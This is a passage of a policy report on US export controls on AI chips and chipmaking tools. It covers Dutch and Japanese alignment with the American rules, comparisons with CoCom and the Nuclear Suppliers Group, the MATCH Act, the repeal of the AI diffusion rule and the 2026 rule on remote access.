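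Computing has no such step. About seven H20s have the same peak speed as one H100 (15,840 ÷ 2,368 = 6.7), although they would lose time exchanging data. Setting the threshold at 4,800 is therefore a choice about how much to inconvenience the buyer. As American companies sell faster chips elsewhere, a fixed threshold widens the gap between those chips and what China can buy, as Sullivan wanted, but it also covers more ordinary products each year. In 2023, BIS exempted slower chips outside data centres so that its new limits would not gradually come to cover them.

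BIS can also change its controls when it chooses. In the 2022 rule it called its chip control "unilateral" and said it would replace it if a multilateral regime adopted controls on the same technology. It needed no other government's agreement, and the 2018 act exempted it from consulting the public first. Some of the restrictions took effect on the day BIS released them. BIS defended the haste by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile tools and parts. It later received 43 relevant comments, which it answered a year afterwards. In January 2023, before it had answered any of them, it extended the controls to Macau (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

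The NSG, which decides by consensus, could not act this fast. It adopted the full-scope safeguards condition fourteen years after the United States did. But the need for consensus also prevents one government from changing the nuclear rules on its own. BIS stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and approved them in August, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 it agreed to case-by-case review of the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100. Foreign manufacturers had to follow the restrictions while they lasted, and their governments had no vote on either decision.

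## Dutch and Japanese alignment with the US controls

Foreign governments have more influence over the tool controls than over the chip controls, because no American company sells the lithography machines that advanced factories need. ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan make them, and Tokyo Electron competes with the American makers of other tools. Between 2019 and 2025 the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted rules close to the American ones without signing a treaty. They had their own security reasons, and they also knew that the United States could use its foreign direct product rule against their companies.

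### From one withheld licence to three sets of rules

EUV machines were already on an international control list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export them. In 2019 the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship a machine to a Chinese customer. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, describes this as a de facto ban imposed under pressure from Washington. No Dutch law forbids the sale, but ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

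The American rules of October 2022 covered much more than EUV. They stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could still supply them. In January 2023 officials from the three governments reached an unpublished understanding in Washington. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their planned controls in March.

Japan's rules, issued under a 1949 foreign trade act, took effect in July 2023 and require a licence for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch rules followed in September and cover ASML's NXT:2000 series and its more advanced immersion DUV machines. The European Union cannot order its members to control goods that are not on an international list, but Article 9 of its dual-use regulation lets each member control them for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch government relied on that article.

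Chinese factories used the delay to stockpile equipment. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites a Financial Times analysis of customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

In October 2023 the United States began to restrict exports of two older ASML lithography machines, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained American parts. ASML then struggled to obtain licences in both countries, and Dutch members of parliament asked the government what this meant for Dutch sovereignty. In September 2024, a day after BIS updated its own rules, the Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that her government would license these models itself. She said she made the decision for the country's security. The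 new Dutch rules copied the American wording on lithography, so the Netherlands regained control over licensing by adopting the American list. In April 2025 it extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment.

### What the allied rules leave out

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan now require licences for much the same machines, but the American rules contain several restrictions that the Dutch and Japanese rules lack.

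| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names China in its tool rules | Yes | No | No |
| Blacklist that includes Chinese chip companies | Yes | No | No, its list covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Licence for citizens who help advanced Chinese factories | Yes | No | No |
| Jurisdiction over tools made abroad | Yes | No | No |
| Default answer for advanced Chinese factories | Refusal | Case by case | Case by case |

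Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell items and services to China that their American competitors could not. The most valuable of these services is maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the American companies KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service tools in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may service even models they can no longer sell there.

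A control based only on a list of goods is also easy to avoid by moving production. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not prevent. The United States would have used the foreign direct product rule in such a case.

Japan has avoided mentioning China because it does not want to offend a large trading partner, and European governments resist singling out any country. This neutral wording does not necessarily weaken the controls, since officials decide each application and can refuse all those for exports to China. But it makes the controls hard to assess from outside, because a Dutch exporter has to apply to learn how officials will treat a sale to China, whereas an American exporter can read in the regulations that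 BIS presumes denial.

### Why the governments did not use the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the obvious forum for such rules, can be slow to add new controls. Founded in 1996, it coordinates 42 states' controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and its list includes EUV machines. Members must agree unanimously to add an item, and they usually get one opportunity a year. CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years even in good conditions. Russia, a member, has obstructed updates to the lists.

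The Wassenaar Arrangement was slow, and its founding document rules out directing it against any state or group of states. China, the intended target of the chip and tool controls, is not a member. Each government also decides its own licences, so a Wassenaar listing would not have obliged the Netherlands to refuse any sale. Some members now coordinate without Russia on goods that the group has not listed, a practice known as "Wassenaar minus one".

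The NSG also includes Russia and decides by consensus, yet it updates its lists. Russia's interests probably explain the difference. It gains nothing from new nuclear-armed states, but in semiconductors it is a buyer that Western governments have been trying to cut off since 2022.

### The comparison with CoCom

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, which met in Paris and dissolved in 1994. CoCom eventually had seventeen members: the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia. It remained an informal agreement because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

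In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) use CoCom's history to argue that the controls on China will weaken over time. They expect the list of controlled goods to keep growing, which makes enforcement harder and gives partners reasons to defect. They also expect China to obtain much of what the controls cover, as the Soviet Union did, and the United States to quarrel with its allies when it tries to force them to comply.

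CoCom's members applied for thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company sell machines for grinding precision ball bearings to the Soviet Union, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused such orders until it learned that French companies were selling similar equipment.

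The allies' worst dispute was over a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions and extended them to European companies working on the project. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, and the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union.

Estimates of CoCom's effect vary. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export-control work, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Both figures come from officials who had reason to want strong controls. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's inability to absorb new technology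 mattered more than CoCom did, and believe China's companies are much better at absorbing it.

They also find that conditions for cooperation are worse today than under CoCom. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded a tenth of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands faces no direct Chinese military threat. The United States now negotiates with each government separately, whereas a CoCom decision applied to every member at once.

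The comparison fits some parts of the chip controls better than others. Toshiba gave in because a competitor was already selling, but ASML has no competitor in EUV and only Nikon in immersion DUV, so governments have two companies to watch and neither can argue that several others are selling. Much of the evidence Lind and Mastanduno give for Chinese evasion concerns chips, which smugglers can carry in a shoebox. But an EUV machine is about the size of a school bus and takes months to assemble, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*. China got most of its restricted lithography machines legally, by buying them before the rules applied.

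Such buying supports the argument about institutions, since the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect nine and eleven months after the American ones. Yet Lind and Mastanduno oppose the new CoCom that Wolf and the analyst Emily Weinstein have proposed. They fear that a formal body would force governments to choose between the United States and China, and that South Korea might refuse to join. The concern about South Korea is plausible, because the country has no comparable law and relies on its companies to follow the American rules. Without a formal body, however, governments must accept the delays of separate negotiations.

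Their prediction about quarrels has been the most accurate so far. Seven months after they published it, members of Congress introduced a bill that would force the allies to copy the American rules or have the United States apply its own.

### The MATCH Act

Republicans and Democrats introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in both chambers in April 2026. The bill would bar sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China. All factories and affiliates of five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) would face a presumption of denial. For these companies, the restriction would also apply to spare parts and to the servicing of machines they already own. An amendment removed a ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures.

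Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes a bill that would give American agencies 60 days after it becomes law to identify the equipment and factories it covers. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to persuade supplier countries, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt equivalent controls. If it failed, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to tools made by those countries' companies.

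Representative Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the House bill, says that Chinese companies use front companies and third countries to get around the current rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), sponsors also say that a company with both older and advanced plants can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one. Restricting the whole company would remove that option. It would also cover a new subsidiary from the day the company created it, while BIS now has to assess affiliates one by one.

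Some supporters also want to limit the president's discretion over the controls. BIS has not substantially tightened the tool controls since December 2024, and the Trump administration has relaxed some of the chip controls. If Congress wrote the tool controls into law, no later administration could relax them on its own, which ChinaTalk notes would make them almost permanent. BIS would lose some of the speed and flexibility that distinguish its controls from the NSG's, and correcting a badly chosen limit might take another act of Congress.

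### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government had objected to the US bill to curb ASML's sales by May, and did so more forcefully in November. It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

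The Netherlands objects mainly because it wants to set its own export policy and judge licences case by case. It does not reject controls as such, and has restricted the same family of machines since 2023. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, took the same position on 30 November, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

Dutch politicians also argue that the bill would help China. In an unusual letter to Congress, the Dutch parliament warned that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This argument is weaker than the one about sovereignty, because China was planning its own chip supply chain before the controls and the Dutch rules already give it a reason to replace ASML's machines. A servicing ban would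 strengthen that reason, but nobody has shown by how much.

Sjoerdsma has also complained that the United States lets very advanced AI chips go to China while demanding more restrictions from its allies. At the time, Washington was still willing to license the H200 to Chinese buyers. Congress has partly addressed his complaint, because the package that contains the MATCH Act also includes a bill to block sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

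### What ASML could lose

ASML earned 33 percent of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. For 2026 it expects revenue of €44–45 billion, with 20 percent, or about €9 billion, from China. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a complete ban on servicing would reduce revenue by 14–15 percent and operating income by 16–17 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

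Losing sales of new machines would hurt ASML less than losing service income. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned output in both 2027 and 2028. *ASML Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, suggests that the company could offer Chinese customers' delivery slots to others. This would work only if the other customers wanted immersion machines as well as EUV machines. Service income is harder to replace because ASML cannot move the more than 300 machines it has already installed in China.

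The bill's restrictions on servicing could also affect China the fastest. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a new sales ban would have little effect on them for some time. Without ASML's maintenance, however, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months. These estimates are uncertain because Chinese engineers might learn to maintain some machines themselves, but they explain why the bill's sponsors and opponents have argued so much about service contracts.

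### The bill in December 2026

By July, supporters of the MATCH Act were trying to attach it and two other chip measures to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. This would make the Act much harder to stop, because opponents would have to hold up military funding and policy. China's government denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

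On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the measures. His was the last approval supporters needed among congressional leaders, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had softened one provision so that ASML and Tokyo Electron would need American permission to service restricted tools, rather than being forbidden to do so outright. Dassen's estimate therefore describes a worst case, and the actual loss would depend on how many applications BIS approved. The change does not resolve the Dutch complaint about sovereignty, since a Dutch company would still have to ask Washington before repairing a Dutch machine in China.

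As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text or voted on it, and observers expected a vote in mid-December. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump could still ask for changes, but the bill has come through the stage when the White House usually lobbies for them. Jetten may have a better chance of influencing how the administration applies the law. If the 60-day and 150-day periods run one after the other, a bill signed in late December would give the allies until about July 2027.

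European governments are also discussing how they might respond. The Russian technology site CNews, citing Reuters, mentions the EU's Blocking Statute, which protects European companies against foreign laws that reach into the EU. The EU adopted it in 1996 in response to American laws on Cuba, Libya and Iran, and last used it in 2018, again over Iran. Many large European companies left Iran that year anyway to keep access to the American market. ASML would face the same choice, and it also needs American components for its machines.

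### How voluntary the alignment is

The United States has also pressured other governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) successfully, as with the 2008 waiver for India, but any participating government can block an NSG decision. The Netherlands has no such veto over the American rules on chipmaking tools. It can adopt them or negotiate over them, and if it refuses, the United States can apply them to ASML directly.

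How far US pressure affected the Dutch decisions is disputed. An anonymous former Biden administration official, who was in a position to know, told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress". Dutch ministers have said that they acted for national security, and both accounts may be true. The evidence of pressure is strongest for 2024, when the Dutch government took over controls that the United States had already imposed.

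Japan seems to have had more freedom than the Netherlands to set its own controls. Its territorial dispute with China gave it stronger reasons of its own to restrict exports. It also declined to extend its controls to chipmaking chemicals, an important Japanese export, and chose not to presume that export license applications would be denied. It would probably have conceded more if it had been acting only under threat.

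The MATCH Act would remove much of this room by setting a deadline for agreement and a penalty for missing it. In the short run this might produce stricter and more uniform rules than the NSG has ever had. The long-run risk is that companies will stop using American parts so that American law no longer applies to their products. The precedent is again satellites, where the American share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno, though other causes may have contributed. ASML could not quickly replace its American suppliers, but each new demand from Washington gives it and the Dutch government more reason to try.

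## The AI diffusion rule, its repeal and the 2026 rule on remote access

The Dutch and Japanese controls cover machines that only a few factories can use, but a finished AI chip will work in almost any data centre. The United States therefore also had to decide what to do about chips in countries that were neither close allies nor targets. By 2024 a company in Beijing could not legally buy Nvidia's best processors, but a company in Malaysia could buy them and rent out their computing power over the internet.

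The Biden administration responded with the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which limited how much computing power most countries could buy. The Trump administration never enforced it. Its own rule, which took effect in November 2026, sets no limits by country and depends mainly on who uses the chips.

### Three groups of countries

BIS announced the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Its exceptions and limits divided countries into three groups, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls tiers.

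Buyers in 18 partner countries faced no restrictions. The list in PolicyRisk, an aggregator of Federal Register text, includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies the United States needs for its other controls. It also includes Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Norway and nine more members of the European Union. The other 17 EU members, among them Poland and Portugal, were in the middle group with India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes formed the bottom group, which could not buy the chips.

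The middle group had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives its limits in GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia sells, of roughly the H100's class:

| Buyer in the middle group | Limit |
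|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700 GPUs, with no licence and no effect on the national cap |
| All buyers without special approval | 50,000 GPUs per country, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington |
| Approved operator from any country outside the bottom group | 320,000 GPUs over two years |
| Approved operator from a close ally | 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in a middle-group country |

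Once a company was approved, its chips stopped counting against its host country's cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists the security requirements for approval, which covered a data-centre operator's ownership, staff and supply chain and included FedRAMP High, the standard that cloud services must meet to hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. According to a later Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, operators also had to report extensively, and American companies had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. Approved operators still could not build the very largest data centres in much of the world, though BIS planned to raise the size limit every year.

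The rule also restricted model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, so a limit on chips would have achieved less if the weights could be exported freely. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if their developers kept the weights private. Developers could still publish the weights of open models. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) calls these the first American export controls on AI models.

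### The likeness to nuclear conditions of supply

BIS, like the nuclear suppliers, offered access in return for safeguards. Under its licensing policy, officials weighed, among other things, "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient" (quoted in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). A government could double its national cap by aligning its export controls with American ones. The NSG similarly expects a state that buys enrichment equipment to follow the group's guidelines in its own exports.

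The nuclear guidelines, however, do not ration ordinary buyers. A state under full-scope safeguards may order as many power reactors as it can pay for, because IAEA inspectors will account for the nuclear material in all of them. BIS had nobody to count chips in 120 countries, but a national cap at least limited how many could be diverted.

The security duties would have protected chips and weights from thieves and foreign agents, which makes them closer to the physical protection of a nuclear plant than to IAEA safeguards. The IAEA uses safeguards to check whether the buyer's own government is breaking its promise not to build a bomb, and BIS asked the middle group for no promise that specific.

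The two regimes also treated allies differently. Japan and Germany have to accept full-scope safeguards on the same terms as Brazil, while under the diffusion rule they would have bought chips without limits or inspection. American nuclear law does have a favoured list for exports of know-how. In 2013 the Energy Department proposed to put 46 destinations on it. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that all 46 were covered by a nuclear cooperation agreement and that all but Taiwan, which had an equivalent arrangement, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. A government left off that list could see which agreements it had to sign. The White House described its 18 chip partners as places with strong protection for technology and interests aligned with America's, which gave an excluded government much less guidance on how to qualify.

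### Reasons and objections

The White House wanted to stop China and other adversaries from training advanced models on chips sold to third countries. It also wanted to keep the industry from moving offshore and to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". According to Carnegie, these aims rested on the assumption that more computing power and data would produce the major advances of the next decade. If so, the location of the largest data centres would matter a great deal, whether or not China could use them.

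These aims were hard to combine, because a country that can buy only a limited number of American chips has a reason to look for chips elsewhere. The administration replied that the overwhelming majority of orders would be small enough to need no licence. That was probably true, but the exemption did not help governments that hoped to build a large AI industry.

American technology companies warned that the rule would harm their business. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes how simple restrictions on China and a few other countries had grown into rules on who could import chips, how many they could import, where the chips could go and how their owners must guard them. Fatih Oktay, writing in The Diplomat, objected that the framework would divide countries into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to their willingness to side with the United States against China.

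This division was largely symbolic at first for most of the 120 countries, since few of them expected to order 50,000 advanced GPUs soon. It mattered more to India and the Gulf states, which planned large purchases. It was also an affront to the excluded EU members, which share a single market with Germany and France but would have had to buy chips on different terms.

The Trump administration shared several of these objections. BIS said in May 2025 that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. President Trump toured the Middle East that month, and ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* reports that several large chip deals for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates followed. A national cap would have been awkward for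 an administration that wanted to negotiate such sales one at a time.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

The United States stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025 but did not repeal it then, although people often say it did. BIS had published the rule on 15 January and given companies 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the bureau told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule. BIS promised to publish a formal repeal later and to issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

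The repeal and the remote access rule came eighteen months later in one document. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates its filing to 16 November 2026 and its publication, when the new rule took effect, to 19 November. Until then, the text of the diffusion rule had stayed in the regulations, and companies were unsure which parts still applied, because some merely restated older guidance. BIS issued the new rule as an interim final rule, which applies at once while the public comments on it.

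The repeal removed the three tiers, the special approval for data centres and the control on model weights, but BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new rule depends on this reach, which keeps advanced chips from foreign foundries under American jurisdiction wherever the buyer is, even after they are built into a server.

### Renting instead of buying

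Since 2023 BIS had required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Most companies read this as a rule about owning or receiving hardware. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the United States had for nearly twenty years not treated the supply of cloud computing power as an export. BIS reasoned in its guidance that the provider does not ship any goods, software or technology to the customer.

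Chinese companies could therefore rent the chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly appearing regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but others stayed in those countries and served Chinese customers remotely. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at a Washington think tank, cited as an example the White House's statement that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

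Nvidia lobbied against restrictions on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Its position weakened in autumn 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Reports linked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies sending any of them to China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the new rule came out within days. Fedasiuk thinks the affair made the government much more willing to act.

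### The 12 million threshold

Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives restricted customers more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. Restricted customers are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

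Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP scores. An H100 scores about 15,832, so the limit is equal to 758 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system are enough to exceed the 2026 rule's limit. The diffusion rule had exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer each year, more than twice that limit. However, the exemption applied to purchases, while the new limit applies to the computing power that restricted customers can use.

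The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". By a rough calculation, 758 H100s would need more than four years, even at their peak 16-bit speed, to perform 10^26 operations, the amount at which the diffusion rule began to control closed models. The limit is so low that it also applies to Chinese companies that only want to run finished models or train modest ones.

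BIS anticipated some ways around the rule. An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing its customers among sites, because linked data centres that share their work count as one. A Chinese laboratory could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model on them, since a network good enough for that would probably make the sites count as one. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the computing power to train or supply models for a Chinese company.

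Sellers must do much of the checking. A company that ships servers to a foreign data centre has to obtain the results of the centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers. If the centre does not supply these results, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This resembles Red Flag 27, the warning about connected chip factories, but goes further because the seller must investigate people it has no contract with.

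The rule has two notable gaps. Operators may exceed the limit if the computing power is only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for online shops and social media companies, and if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses its capacity in Malaysia could try to rent the same chips in Virginia, where the American authorities would find them easier to monitor.

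### Licences for five countries

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it sees a higher than normal risk that someone there will divert them. Fedasiuk says the four Asian countries were included because they are hubs for smuggling chips or renting them to Chinese laboratories. He finds Brazil harder to explain, but points to its growing computing capacity and its looser rules on disclosing who runs a company. Holland & Knight adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions among companies that Washington has already approved.

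Officials decide applications for the five countries case by case. They consider the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports the recipient, model and number of chips each month. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Malaysia or Brazil, although their data centres are still subject to the 12 million limit.

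The diffusion rule would have applied to all five countries and a hundred others. Under the new rule, Poland or India can buy any number of chips without a licence, as long as their data centres do not serve restricted customers above the limit. The Trump administration therefore still aims to deny computing power to China but no longer tries to decide how much other countries should have.

A Chinese company could also design its own AI chip and order it from a foundry abroad. BIS already presumed that advanced logic chips were restricted unless the foundry could show otherwise, and the new rule gives the foundry fewer ways to do so when the designer is Chinese or from one of the five countries. The rule may also hurt some designers from friendly countries, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli companies that BIS has not already approved.

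### Rights that follow the goods

Supplier governments have long kept some control over nuclear goods after delivery, mainly through the NSG's conditions on resale. The United States adds its own conditions in its nuclear cooperation agreements, which by law must meet minimum non-proliferation standards. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), negotiators weigh these against trade, energy security and other aims.

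The remote-access rule also applies to chips after they have been exported. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory above the limit, BIS treats the change in use as a new transfer within the country. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Since November, a company that ships chips without needing a licence must warn the recipient that a later change of this kind will need authorisation.

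Nuclear retransfer rights rest on the consent of the buyer's government, which gives its assurances before the sale. BIS, by contrast, is applying the new duty to chips that foreign companies already own, although it was not a term of the original sale. A data centre already serving restricted customers above the limit has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". The United States also imposed new terms on existing nuclear fuel customers in 1978, and India turned to France. A Malaysian operator would find it harder to replace Nvidia today, but it might place its next order with another supplier.

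A foreign utility that pays Urenco to enrich uranium takes away a material that inspectors can weigh and that remains under safeguards, whereas a Chinese laboratory that rents chips takes away a file. Once the laboratory has downloaded its trained model, the owner of the data centre has nothing left to recover. The United States also no longer applies export controls to model weights, even those of its own companies' closed models. The remote-access rule can therefore work only before or during the rental. It relies on customer records that the operator itself compiles, and no agency like the IAEA checks them.

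Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations. An NSG participant can stop supplying a customer that breaks its commitments, but the group has no procedure for punishing a country because its private companies are careless.

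### Doubts about BIS's authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of goods, software and technology. It is unclear whether that covers selling time on a computer. Fedasiuk says Commerce Department lawyers considered the question as early as the mid-2000s and decided the department had no such authority. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to provide that authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS had supported the bill, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. The Senate had not passed the bill when the rule came out.

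The rule's defenders can answer that BIS has formally restricted the chips according to their use, not regulated computing as a service. BIS has imposed restrictions of this kind for years, for example by requiring licences for ordinary spare parts going to advanced chip factories in China. This argument is reasonable for new shipments but weaker for chips already installed, because BIS has to treat a change of customer as a transfer even though the hardware has not moved or changed hands. WilmerHale also points out that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would protect an operator from.

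BIS also alarmed lawyers by claiming that the 2023 rule had always required a licence when a restricted company was the buyer behind a transaction, or remotely used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. Companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. The old guidance concerned the cloud service and the new reading concerns the export of the chips behind it, so the two can technically be reconciled. But exporters had little reason to read the 2023 rule this way while BIS was saying that cloud computing was outside its regulations and asking Congress for power to regulate it.

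A court might not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal rules. An opponent would probably have to show that the bureau had exceeded its powers altogether, and few companies that depend on BIS for licences are eager to sue it.

The government seems to have been divided over the rule. The BIS (2026) press release describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of disagreement between agencies, which could matter for enforcement because BIS officials will have to decide on licences and investigate breaches.

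### Early reactions

Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the rule arrived, much as Chinese factories stockpiled lithography machines in 2023. Renting capacity early offers less protection than stockpiling machines, because the 90-day deadline also applies to arrangements made before the rule.

According to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), published by The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet, Malaysia's trade minister said in the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. If Malaysia does this, BIS would be able to check operators' records against information from the Malaysian government. Fedasiuk welcomed the rule as overdue but said everything would depend on enforcement.

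Companies can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027, and law firms expect many to concern the 12 million threshold and how it combines linked data centres. BIS may revise both. The Remote Access Security Act could also give BIS a firmer legal basis, but if the Senate does not pass the bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

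## AI chips licensed or designed for China

American officials were approving sales of advanced chips to China while they were working out how to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in Malaysia. Nvidia and its American rival AMD have reached Chinese customers legally by designing chips weak enough to escape the controls and by applying for licences to sell stronger ones.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

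After the 2022 rule, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China. Both exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100, the models Nvidia sold elsewhere. The A800 and H800 matched those models' calculating speed for AI work, and Nvidia could sell them to China until the 2023 rule banned them.

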